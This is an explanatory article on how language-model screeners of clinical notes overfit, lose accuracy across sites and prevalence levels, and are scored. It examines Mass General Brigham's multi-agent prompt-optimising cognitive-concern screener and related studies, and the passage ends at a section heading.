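# Overfitting in language-model tools that screen clinical notes, and whether domain adaptation reduces it

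## What overfitting means for tools that read clinical notes

Clinical notes are the free text in a patient's medical record, including admission histories, progress notes, discharge summaries and records of phone calls. They often contain findings missing from the coded parts of the record, such as a daughter's remark that her father has begun to repeat himself. A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce text, can read these notes far faster than staff can. Hospitals are now testing tools that use these models to flag patients who may have an undiagnosed condition.

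Developers write and adjust such a tool on a development set, a collection of notes that people have already labelled as showing the condition or not. The tool overfits when it fits quirks of that collection, so that it performs worse on new notes of the same kind. People use the word for almost any disappointing result at a new hospital, which confuses four different problems. The tool may have overfitted a small development set. The new hospital may write its notes differently. Its patients may have the condition less often, or in forms that are harder to spot. Or the people who labelled its notes may have used a different rule for what counts as a case.

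### From note to flag

*Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Amariglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical pipeline at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. It was built to find older adults who had passed a cognitive test but whose notes recorded worries about memory or thinking. The program cut each note into sections of up to 300 words. Med42-v2-8B, a small open model that its makers had trained further on clinical data, decided whether each section mentioned a cognitive concern and copied out the relevant words. The team wrote the small model's prompt to miss as few concerns as possible and accepted the false alarms. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, then reread only the sections that the small model had marked. A patient counted as positive if at least one note from the previous year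 passed both steps, and 2,175 of 15,750 patients were positive.

Developers use labelled notes to make decisions at almost every step of building such a tool. One is how to word the prompt. Wang and colleagues revised theirs over several rounds, and stricter wording cut false alarms but missed more true cases. Developers may also add worked examples to the prompt, and the choice of examples affects the answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to fit the training notes. Some tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for a positive result. Others need a rule for combining many notes into one verdict. If one positive note is enough, a patient with a hundred notes has a much higher risk of a false alarm than a patient with three. Finally, the developer keeps the version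 that scores highest on the development set, which also fits the tool to that set even though no version is edited at that point.

### What the scores count

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is closer to the lower of the two. The table shows results for the same tool, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, in three groups of 1,000 patients that differ only in prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition.

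| | 500 cases | 100 cases | 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 400 | 80 | 16 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Non-cases flagged | 50 | 90 | 98 |
| Non-cases left unflagged | 450 | 810 | 882 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Sensitivity stays put because only the cases enter into it, and the tool treats each case as it did before. The same goes for specificity and the non-cases. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) has the argument in probability notation: prevalence does not affect the true-positive and false-positive rates, but it does affect precision. Precision mixes the two groups. With a for sensitivity, b for specificity and φ for prevalence,

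precision = aφ / (aφ + (1 − b)(1 − φ)),

and *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) has the corresponding formula for F1, which is 2 / (1/a + 1/precision). As φ shrinks, false alarms from the growing crowd of non-cases swamp the hits. F1 must then fall, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also shows algebraically. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, works differently again. It needs a score for each patient instead of a yes or no, and it equals the chance that the tool ranks a random case above a random non-case, with 0.5 for guessing. Since it compares cases with non-cases pair by pair, prevalence does not move it.

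Prevalence can differ greatly between hospitals. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) labelled 380 notes from two American institutions for 29 conditions and ran 46 models on them. Blood loss anaemia appeared in 0.6% of the notes from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and 26.5% of those from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The tool in the table would have an F1 below 0.1 on that condition at the first and about 0.77 at the second, even though it read the notes equally well at both. One of the smallest models they tested, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion weights, answered yes to practically everything. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, and its precision was 15.1%, the share of yes labels in the whole data set.

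Reported accuracy also depends on how the test notes are chosen. Wang and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 95.7% and a precision of 93.5% on 500 sections of notes. Because concerns were rare (1.2% of notes), they had sampled those sections according to the small model's own classifications to get more positives. This leaves precision intact but distorts sensitivity. Each missed case among the sampled negatives represents many more in an archive of 605,177 notes, so the 95.7% probably overstates the pipeline's sensitivity across the archive.

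The invariance in the table also holds only if the cases remain the same kind of cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that many diseases lie on a continuum and that tests mostly go wrong on people near the cut-off. When they simulated a population whose average moved along that continuum, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% along with prevalence. Their worked example compares two reports on one test for bacterial infection. The first report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In the second, which covered the general population, sensitivity was 72% and specificity 92%. At a prevalence of 10%, a positive result would be correct 78% of the time using the first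 report's figures and 50% of the time using the second's.

Clinical notes also vary in how plainly the writer recorded the finding. A note that says "Mild dementia, on donepezil" is an easy case, while one that only mentions lost keys in passing is a hard one. Case mix includes both how severe or obvious the cases are and how well the notes document them. It often changes together with prevalence, because a development set with a high proportion of cases tends to come from a specialist clinic.

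One can detect a pure prevalence shift by reweighting the development results to the new hospital's prevalence. If the reweighted precision and F1 match what the new hospital measured, and sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, prevalence explains the drop. If sensitivity has changed, one can group the cases by how plainly the note states the condition and compare sensitivity within each group. Similar sensitivity within groups, with more hard cases at the new hospital, suggests that case mix explains the change. Because a pure prevalence shift leaves sensitivity unchanged, prevalence alone cannot explain the fall in sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.62 reported in Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*.

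### Choosing the best of seven prompts

Suppose a developer writes seven prompts that would each give the right answer on 80% of notes in the long run, but doesn't know this. The developer scores all seven on a sample of labelled notes and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score differs from the true accuracy by chance, typically by about the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of notes. Because the prompts are equally good, the winner scored highest by chance, and on average its score is too high.

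The average amount by which the best of the seven scores is too high depends on the distribution of their maximum. Let F(x) be the chance that a single score is at or below x. If the scores are independent, the chance that all seven are at or below x is F(x)^7, which is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The best score therefore tends to be higher than a typical one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves this for two or more versions, as long as the scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve with density f, and x is measured in standard errors from the truth, the average maximum is the integral of x · 7F(x)^6 f(x), which is 1.35 standard errors above the truth.

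If seven prompts each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 20 notes, the standard error of each score is 8.9 points, and the best score will be about 92% on average, 12 points too high. (Scores on 20 notes move in steps of five points, and an exact binomial calculation gives 11 points instead of 12.) The chance that at least one prompt scores 90% or better is four in five. With 200 notes, the standard error is 2.8 points and the best score is about 4 points too high.

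Testing more versions increases the excess more slowly than adding notes reduces it. Going from four versions to sixteen raises the multiplier from 1.03 to 1.77, while four times as many notes halve the standard error. But only the positive notes count toward sensitivity, so a developer who picks the most sensitive of seven prompts on 200 notes, 20 of them positive, again gets an excess of about 12 points.

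Real prompt versions are not independent, and this reduces the bias. Versions of one prompt share most of their wording and are tested on the same notes, so nearly all of them get a confusing note wrong and all of them do better on an easy one. This raises or lowers their scores together without giving any version an advantage. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon and Witten, 2014), which studied gene data, shows that if all candidates are equally good and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5 the 12 points become 8.5, and at 0.9 they become just under 4. Some real prompt families are very highly correlated. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of model "debates" over whether evidence supports a claim, the best prompt version got 49 of 120 held-out examples wrong, and every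 other version got those same 49 wrong.

Automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program rewrites the instructions to raise a score, makes overfitting more likely because it tests many versions on the same notes. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, proposing four candidates a round and keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a selection set. They estimated true accuracy on a separate 600 items. With a selection set of 16 items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Published optimisers did no better with small sets. With 16 validation items, one of them, GEPA, appeared to gain 18.8 points on a task of sorting banking queries, but the real gain was 1.2. None of the tasks involved clinical notes,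 so the size of the gap may not carry over, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject of the text.

If the seven prompts really are equally good, choosing the one that scored highest by luck makes the reported figure wrong but does not harm patients. The harm comes when a small set hides real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, two prompt versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points on the 120 held-out examples. A developer with only the 24 examples would have had no basis for choosing between them.

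Developers can detect overfitting by testing the tool on a held-out set of labelled notes from the same source that nobody used during development. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this separation keeps the choice among prompts from biasing the final estimate, even if the model never trains on the notes. The gap between the development score and the held-out score measures the overfitting. Hu and Tang found that even 64 fresh items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that when developers reuse a test set over many rounds, information from it leaks into the tool and the reported performance drifts away from the tool's real performance.

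The gap between development and held-out scores is sometimes small. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), an automatic loop refined prompts on 150 discharge summaries, and each of three prompt variants had nearly the same median agreement score on 150 held-out summaries. But the score measured agreement between the answers that different prompts produced. Different prompts can give the same wrong answer, so this result is less reassuring than a similar one based on human labels would have been.

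### The same finding in two hospitals

Good performance on held-out notes from one hospital is weak evidence that a tool will work at another. The three invented fragments below all record that an older man's memory is getting worse.

- Hospital A, template and problem list: "Neuro ROS: [x] memory change [ ] headache [ ] dizziness. Problem list: R41.3 Other amnesia."
- Hospital B, narrative: "Daughter called. He has told her the same story three times this week. Still pays his own bills. Will revisit in spring."
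- Hospital B, abbreviations: "72M c/o STM loss x6 mo, A&Ox3, ref to MDU."

ROS is the review of systems, a checklist of symptoms, and R41.3 is a diagnosis code for memory loss. STM is short-term memory, and MDU is Hospital B's own shorthand for its memory disorders unit. A developer at Hospital A learns that the template prints "memory change" in every note, and adds an instruction to the prompt to count the symptom only if its box is ticked. The instruction would also work on a thousand new notes from Hospital A, so the prompt has not overfitted. Hospital B's notes have no boxes, so the tool may well miss both patients. This kind of loss is called site shift, where a difference between institutions lowers performance even though the tool did not overfit its own data.

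Studies of real records show that clinical notes differ between institutions and within them. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* compares how staff at three institutions recorded whether patients could manage daily activities. Two relied heavily on standard questionnaires, but in quite different ways, and the third did not show this pattern. According to *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing*, document names, note structures and local templates differ between sites in the American eMERGE network, which shares methods for finding patients in records. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* describes a study of a change of record system at two Mayo Clinic sites, where the structure and meaning of notes varied enough to affect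 how well language tools carried over. In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, prompt length also differed, averaging about 6,800 tokens (word pieces) at one centre and 8,100 at the other, patient records included. Local shorthand can also make a tool miss cases at its own institution. Wang and colleagues found institutional abbreviations and indirect references, such as a mention of a "memory unit", in the cases their pipeline had missed.

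Testing a finished tool unchanged on another institution's data, called external validation, reveals site shift. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* tests models that assign diagnosis codes this way. Mistral reached an F1 of 0.736 on notes from a live trial at one hospital and 0.618 at a second hospital with a different documentation style. BERT, an older model, fell from 0.421 to 0.115. Pooled sensitivity also fell, from 0.696 to 0.573 for Mistral. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the style of the notes, since the patients and coding habits may also have differed.

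Differences in labelling deserve particular scrutiny when a tool performs worse at a second hospital. Suppose a note records a phone call from a daughter who is concerned about the patient. If the labelling rule is "any concern from the patient or a relative", the note is a case. If the rule requires a clinician's own assessment, it is not, and a tool that flags it is marked wrong for an answer that would be correct under the first rule. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, and they argue that no clean statistical correction exists for it without assumptions about how the rules differ. Someone may have to relabel part of the data, which would also show how much the labels contributed to the drop in performance. If one team labels a sample from both hospitals by the same written rule, any part of the drop that disappears was due to the labels rather than the tool.

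Few comparisons between hospitals are free of labeling differences. Mukherjee and colleagues had a medical student label the notes from one institution and a radiology resident label those from the other, under the same senior radiologist, so a small part of the difference in prevalence could come from the readers. They also cite evidence that billing codes, a common and cheap source of labels, are often inconsistent across institutions. Annotators can disagree even within one project. The two in Wang and colleagues' study agreed on 90% of the first 100 sections, with a κ (agreement beyond chance) of 0.70.

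The causes can also occur together, and mistaking one for another leads to the wrong remedy. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) built a procedure for telling some of them apart without new labels. It estimates the prevalence at the new site from the model's outputs, resamples the original data to that prevalence, and compares the two sets again. If the difference disappears, prevalence was the cause, and if it persists, the inputs themselves have changed. Recalibrating the output can correct a prevalence shift but may make matters drastically worse if the inputs have changed. They worked on X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, where a new scanner is roughly comparable to a new template in notes. With 250 mammography exams, comparing model outputs caught only 25% of scanner changes, while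 nearly all the methods that compared image features caught at least 80%. Monitoring a screening tool by its flag rate could therefore miss changes in the inputs.

### Forms of domain adaptation

If the notes really do differ, the natural response is domain adaptation, which means changing a model or its prompt to suit a target field or hospital. The methods differ mainly in what they require from the hospital. Zero-shot use, with instructions only, is the starting point and needs no training data. Adapting the prompt means adding local vocabulary or a few worked examples, which requires a modest number of labelled notes and someone who knows the hospital's shorthand. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hospital needs a model whose weights it can train, suitable hardware and usually far more labelled notes. LoRA, a popular and lighter form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights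 and leaves the rest unchanged. Continued pre-training needs no labels. It trains the model on a large body of raw text from the field, typically by having it fill in hidden words, but it takes computing time and risks losing some of the model's general ability with language. Pre-training from scratch on specialist text avoids inheriting an unsuitable vocabulary but takes a very large corpus and a great deal of computing. *CardioLM* (Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes these last two options and adds that a hospital can do the training on its own machines, so that private records never leave the building.

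Their own experiment is a reason not to judge adaptation by how well a model predicts the new text. They continued the pre-training of small models on biomedical and cardiology text in seven languages. Pseudo-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell by up to a factor of eight on cardiology text. But when the adapted and unadapted models were fine-tuned identically to find diseases, symptoms, procedures and medications in case reports, their F1 scores differed by at most 0.04. Finding terms in published case reports is easier and tidier than screening hospital notes, so adaptation might help more with screening. However, Gabriel (2025), in *Reply to Wang* (a different Wang), notes that writing styles differ between health systems and that a model pre-trained on one institution's notes may not generalise to another's.

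Adaptation also uses up labelled notes. Once a hospital has tuned a prompt or a set of weights on its own notes, those notes are a development set, and the tool's score on them can overstate its performance on new notes, as with the best of seven prompts. The hospital needs a second batch of labelled notes for local validation, which means testing a tool on data from the institution that will use it.

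## The Mass General Brigham screener for cognitive concerns

In a study published in npj Digital Medicine in January 2026, Jiazi Tian and colleagues at Mass General Brigham built a screener that reads a patient's notes and determines whether they record a concern about memory or thinking. They had more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients, or about 17 notes each. They held out a second set of labelled patients, and testing on it showed that sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.62. The team also tuned a prompt by hand and scored it on the same two sets of patients for comparison with the automatic method.

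### Five agents against an expert's prompt

The screener comes from the Clinical Augmented Intelligence group (CLAI) at Massachusetts General Hospital. According to CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), it consists of five agents, each of them a call to a language model with its own instructions. The specialist agent reads the notes and answers yes or no, with reasons. One improver agent then goes through the cases that the specialist missed and writes down the evidence in the notes that should have counted. Another does the same for the false alarms. Two summariser agents turn these criticisms into a new prompt for the specialist. The cycle repeats until the scores reach preset targets or stop improving. (This loop can become unstable when cases are rare, as Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*,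 found with the same software.)

The whole system runs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, so no patient data leaves the hospital. Hossein Estiri, who directs the group, told Fierce Healthcare's *Study* that a solid laptop is enough, and that the method was much cheaper "because you don't need a human". No human was needed to write the prompts, but clinicians had already labelled the patients, and without those labels the agents would have had no errors to work on. Any hospital repeating the exercise would need labels too.

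HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026) reports that, for the comparison, experts refined a prompt by hand over several rounds and across three language models. The team tuned on a refinement set in which half the patients were cases, then tested on a validation set in which a third were. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that both sets came from the same three years of notes in one hospital registry. The validation set is therefore a held-out set, and the study has no external validation.

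The agents' prompt had a higher F1 than the expert's on the refinement set (0.93 versus 0.87) but a lower one on the validation set (0.74 versus 0.81). CLAI's page is subtitled "And Outperform Human Prompt Engineering" and gives only the refinement scores. Those are weaker evidence than the validation scores because the agents had spent the whole loop improving their results on the same patients.

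### How much prevalence explains

CLAI attributes the fall in sensitivity to "prevalence shift", the drop in the share of cases from 50% to 33%, and calls it a calibration problem that every medical AI system faces. A change in prevalence can't lower sensitivity, but it does affect F1, so it could have caused some of the fall in F1.

Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, a paper on models that predict the activity of chemicals, show how to rebuild any such score from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. In the same symbols as before, their method gives

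F1 = 2aφ / (aφ + φ + (1 − b)(1 − φ)).

CLAI and the hospital did not publish the specificity in the refinement set, but it can be calculated from the formula. With φ at 0.5, a at 0.91 and F1 at 0.93, the false-alarm rate 1 − b is 0.047, so specificity was about 0.95. The published figures are rounded, so any specificity from 0.94 to 0.97 would fit them. If both rates stay fixed and φ falls to one third, F1 falls to about 0.91.

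| Agents' prompt | Refinement set | If only prevalence had changed | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.93 | about 0.91 | 0.74 |

Prevalence therefore accounts for roughly 0.02 of the 0.19 fall in F1. The rest came from lower sensitivity, since specificity rose slightly, which on its own would have raised F1.

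### Counting the validation patients

The hospital's release, CLAI's page and the press reports all leave out the number of validation patients, but one can infer it. Fierce Healthcare reports 16 apparent misses. If these are the 38% of cases that the screener missed, there were 42 cases, of which it found 26. Cases made up a third of the set, so there were about 127 patients, about 85 of them with no recorded concern. Two false alarms among those 85 would give a specificity of 0.98 and an F1 of 52/70, or 0.74. Both match the published figures, so the reconstruction is probably close.

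These are small numbers. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends reporting such scores with 95% intervals, and the method in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* puts the sensitivity between 0.47 and 0.75. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the fall from 0.91, but the size of the fall is quite uncertain. If the two sets together made up the study's 200 patients, the refinement set had only about 73, and one more or one fewer detected case would have changed its sensitivity by almost three percentage points.

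The reversal between the two prompts may also come down to a few patients. A prompt that found 30 of the 42 cases, only four more than the agents' prompt found, with the same two false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.81. HealthDay calls the validation results "comparable", which seems fair, but it would be just as fair to say that the data don't show the agents to be better.

### Overfitting, case mix or labels

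Site shift can't explain the drop, since both sets came from one registry. That leaves overfitting, case mix and labels.

The expert's prompt is the closest thing to a control because it was tested on the same new patients with the same labels. Its F1 fell by only 0.06, a drop that lower prevalence alone could explain. A prompt with sensitivity and specificity of 0.87 has an F1 of 0.87 when half the patients are cases and 0.82 when a third are, close to the 0.81 that the team measured. This calculation assumes an even split between the two kinds of error, but other plausible splits give similar results. If the new patients had simply been harder to classify, the expert's prompt would probably have lost more. The comparison therefore suggests that overfitting caused a substantial part of the agents' loss. It isn't proof, because the experts worked across three models, one of which may handle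 vague notes better, and because different results for four patients could close the gap.

The direction of the errors also fits overfitting. The agents write their rules from mistakes in the refinement set. A rule that lists the phrasings in those patients' notes will miss a case that a different doctor worded differently, but it will seldom flag someone whose notes contain nothing similar. A set of subtler cases would produce the same pattern, and there is some evidence for that too. Mass General Brigham researchers reviewed the errors and found that the screener did well on full narratives and badly where a concern appeared only in a problem list, without supporting text. It also failed to recognise some clinical indicators. If the validation set held more patients of this sort, case mix explains part of the drop.

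Whether the mix of cases also changed depends on how the team drew the balanced set. Picking equal numbers of cases and non-cases at random changes the prevalence but not the mix of cases. Picking the clearest cases changes both. Neither CLAI nor the hospital's release describes how the team drew the set. It would take little work to run the agents' original, unedited prompt on both sets, and the result would help settle the question. If that prompt's sensitivity also fell by about 30 points, the validation patients were harder to classify. If it held steady, rewriting the prompt caused the drop.

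According to TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, the researchers also said they expected the lower sensitivity because they had designed the system to be conservative. But a conservative design would lower sensitivity in both sets, and sensitivity in the refinement set was 0.91.

### Tuning a threshold without a score

CLAI proposes threshold optimisation, recalibration for prevalence, and cost-sensitive learning as repairs. Threshold optimisation requires a graded score, but Cagan and colleagues define the specialist agent's output as either 0 or 1, so it has no threshold to adjust.

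Someone would have to build a score first. Because the model's weights are open, a hospital could set a cut-off on the probability that the model assigns to "yes", although such probabilities are often badly calibrated. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers would not work at the settings that Cagan and colleagues used, because the model then gives the same answer every time. The number of positive notes could also serve as a rough score if the screener judged each note separately. Cagan and colleagues mention that Tian's study used several notes per patient, but the public accounts don't explain how the screener combined them.

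Recalibrating for prevalence would make the tool miss more cases if the cut-off stayed the same. When the share of cases falls from a half to a third, the prior odds that a patient is a case halve. The correction therefore lowers every estimated probability, and the tool would flag fewer patients. Cost-sensitive learning, which penalizes a miss more than a false alarm, would at least push the tool toward missing fewer cases.

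A looser prompt also raises sensitivity, and it doesn't need a score. In a two-step pipeline by Wang, Tian and colleagues, a small model with a loose prompt caught 97.8% of the sections mentioning a concern, at a precision of 64.7%. Rereading by a larger model raised precision to 93.5% and lowered sensitivity by about two percentage points. The sample was enriched with positives, so these figures can't be compared with Tian's 0.62, but they show that a second reading can remove most of the false alarms that a loose prompt lets in.

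### Rechecking the disagreements

Tian and colleagues checked whether the labels themselves were wrong. Independent experts reread the records on which the screener and the labels disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from the clinicians and which from the AI. They sided with the screener in seven of the 16 apparent misses (44%). The hospital's release gives 58% for all disagreements. If the reconstruction above is right, that figure cannot have come from the validation set, which had 18 disagreements. Even if the experts had sided with the screener on both false alarms, the total would have been nine of 18, or 50%. The 58% presumably includes other patients, perhaps from the refinement set.

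There are good reasons to take the relabelling seriously. Fierce Healthcare reports that the people who labelled the patients could see complete medical records, while the screener was given only notes. Labels based on information outside the notes are a harsh standard for the screener. Estiri told Live Science that in many of the disputed cases the screener left patients unflagged because their notes did not directly describe a change in thinking, even where the record listed a diagnosis of cognitive decline.

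Even when the screener reads the notes reasonably, the patient may still have a cognitive problem. If a doctor enters "memory loss" in a problem list and nobody writes about it again, an expert may well call the screener's "no" defensible. But a hospital looking for people whose problems were overlooked would still want the flag, unless the patient is already under care.

Relabelling accounts for at most about half of the drop in sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.62. Removing the seven patients from the list of cases leaves 26 found out of 35, a sensitivity of 0.74. If the experts had also agreed with the tool on both false alarms, it would have found 28 out of 37, or 0.76. Sensitivity on the refinement data might also have risen if its labels had been checked in the same way.

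The procedure also biases the score upward. Experts recheck only the disagreements, so they can change the tool's errors to correct answers but never the reverse. The FDA advises against using such revised results to estimate sensitivity and points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Coin flips would on average have changed eight of the screener's 16 misses to correct answers, and the experts changed seven.

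In the FDA's worked example, a new test and an imperfect comparison test disagree on nine of 220 people, and those nine are retested with a reliable reference test. The new test then appears to catch 45 of 46 cases. Running the reference test on everyone shows that there were 51 cases and the new test caught 44, because both tests had missed the same six people. The same could have happened in Boston. Both the screener and the clinicians classified about 83 validation patients as having no concern. If seven of those patients did have one, sensitivity would fall back to 0.62. The FDA advises also rechecking at least a sample of the agreements, using the best available method of diagnosis.

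*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, likewise finds that statisticians typically advise against rechecking only the disagreements, because doing so biases the estimates. Reviewing them is still useful for learning what went wrong. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, the researchers rechecked GPT-5.2's apparent false alarms to separate invented findings from ones the human readers had overlooked, but they left the reference labels and the main scores unchanged. Tian and colleagues' 0.62 also comes from the original labels, and it is the one to use. Comparing 0.74 with the expert prompt's results would be unfair unless someone rechecked that prompt's disagreements too.

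### One hospital network

Karin Verspoor, who studies AI and health technologies at RMIT University and was not involved in the work, told Live Science that the team had tested the screener on a carefully curated set of notes from a single hospital network. Its accuracy may not carry over to places that document differently. She thinks the only solution is to optimise the system across diverse clinical settings. The drop to 0.62 happened within one network, so any loss from using the screener at other sites would be additional.

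The team acknowledges these limits. "We're publishing exactly the areas in which AI struggles," Estiri said in the hospital's release, and he argued that the field must stop hiding such problems if it wants people to trust clinical AI. He told TechTarget that the screener is not a finished product, and Fierce Healthcare that each health system would have to customise it. The group has released its software, Pythia, to let others do this. The team deserves credit for publishing the validation figures, without which the calculations above would be impossible. But Estiri's remedy differs from Verspoor's. A hospital that runs Pythia on its own notes repeats the step that produced 0.93 in refinement and 0.74 in validation, and it will need enough labelled patients to hold some back for validation.

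It will also need to know how common the condition is among the people it screens. CLAI takes the specificity of 98% to mean that "when it flags a concern, clinicians can trust it". But how far clinicians can trust a flag depends on precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision was about 0.93 in the validation set, where a third of the patients were cases. If 5% of patients were cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 0.62. The specificity estimate is also based on only about two false alarms in 85 patients, for which the FDA's method gives an interval of roughly 0.92 to 0.99. If specificity were 0.92, precision at 5% prevalence would be 0.29.

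Live Science reported that nobody was yet using the screener in clinical practice. Julia Adler-Milstein, a health informatician at the University of California, San Francisco, told the magazine that flags help only if they are accurate, reach the right staff member and lead to a clear next step.

### Agents that divide the evidence

The agents in Tian's system divide the work of editing a prompt. In *CARE-AD* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agents instead assess clinical evidence to predict Alzheimer's disease from the notes of American veterans. A Llama 3.1 8B model, fine-tuned on labelled sentences, picks out possible signs of the disease and sorts them into five categories, such as cognitive impairment or concern from others. The program arranges these signs by the patient's age. Five agents, in the roles of a primary care physician, neurologist, psychiatrist, geriatrician and clinical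 psychologist, each assess the resulting profile, and a sixth combines their opinions into a prediction. The system has no loop that rewrites the agents' prompts to fit labelled patients, so it avoids that source of overfitting. Li and colleagues also excluded from the test the 76 patients whose notes they had annotated for fine-tuning.

The test set had 1,000 patients who later received a diagnosis (cases) and 3,627 who did not (controls). One day before the first diagnosis code, the system flagged 73% of cases and 14% of controls. That result probably overstates its performance, because a manual review found that some patients had been diagnosed before the code appeared. Three years before the first code, it flagged 54% of cases and 29% of controls.

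Li and colleagues emphasize their ten-year result, where accuracy was 0.53, compared with 0.26 to 0.45 for a single model prompted in various ways. Dropping any one of the five specialist roles lowered accuracy to between 0.49 and 0.52. But at ten years the system flagged 38% of the future cases and 43% of the controls, which is slightly worse than guessing, and a program that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of 0.78. Dividing the evidence beat the alternatives they tried, but none of the methods could do the task.

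The results at shorter range are more encouraging, though the test design favored the system in some ways. Li and colleagues counted as cases only patients with at least two Alzheimer's diagnoses, one of them from a specialist clinic, and used people with no dementia code as controls. This excludes many of the uncertain cases a screening clinic would see. They also required five years of notes, and 98% of the patients were men. The specialist agents' prompts could not have overfit, but it is still unknown whether they would work outside the veterans' health system.

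## The same agents applied to three symptoms

The first study of the Mass General Brigham agents covered a single task, and between a third and a half of the patients were cases. In February 2026 Cagan and colleagues, most of whom had worked on that study, ran Pythia, the released version of the software, on rarer findings. They used 400 clinical notes, one per patient, which clinicians had labelled for three symptoms: shortness of breath (23% of notes), chest pain (12%), and brain fog (3%). Brain fog is a common complaint in Long COVID and covers poor memory and concentration, trouble finding words, and slowed thinking. It has no standard clinical vocabulary, and doctors describe it in many different ways.

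Half of the notes formed the development set and half the validation set. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, almost nine times the size of the one in the first study. The team ran it at a temperature of zero, which is meant to produce the same answer each time for the same prompt and note. Any change in the scores between rounds should therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

### The loop step by step

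Pythia started with a prompt that contained only the name of the symptom, such as "brain fog". Each round then had the same steps.

1. The specialist agent reads every development note and answers yes or no.
2. The program computes sensitivity and specificity and compares each with a target that the user has set. If both reach their targets, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise the program works on the measure that fell short, or on sensitivity if both did.
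4. An improver agent criticises each missed case (to raise sensitivity) or each false alarm (to raise specificity).
5. The program discards criticisms with nothing useful in them, and a summariser agent rewrites the prompt from the rest. To raise sensitivity it adds descriptions of the symptom. To raise specificity it adds exclusions and stricter criteria.
6. If the new prompt's F1 is lower than that of the round before, the program goes back to the earlier prompt and rewrites that one instead, with the failed version as an example of what to avoid.

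The loop runs for at most seven rounds. The paper doesn't state the two targets, but the loop ran all seven rounds for all three symptoms, so apparently no prompt met both.

The safeguard in the last step compares each prompt only with the previous round's, so it can accept a prompt that is worse than the best so far. Suppose three successive prompts score 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20. After the second, the program returns to the first and writes a third. The third scores higher than the second, so it passes the check and becomes the basis for the fourth, although its score is half the first's. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a rewrite replaces the current prompt only if it scores higher.

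When a symptom is rare, the agents also have far more evidence for correcting false alarms than for correcting missed cases. A prompt that is too loose can raise dozens of false alarms among the 194 or so development notes without brain fog, and the agents turn all of them into exclusions. A prompt that is too strict can miss at most about six notes, so the agents have to widen the description of brain fog using a handful of examples, which may all come from doctors with similar habits.

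### Seven rounds of rewriting

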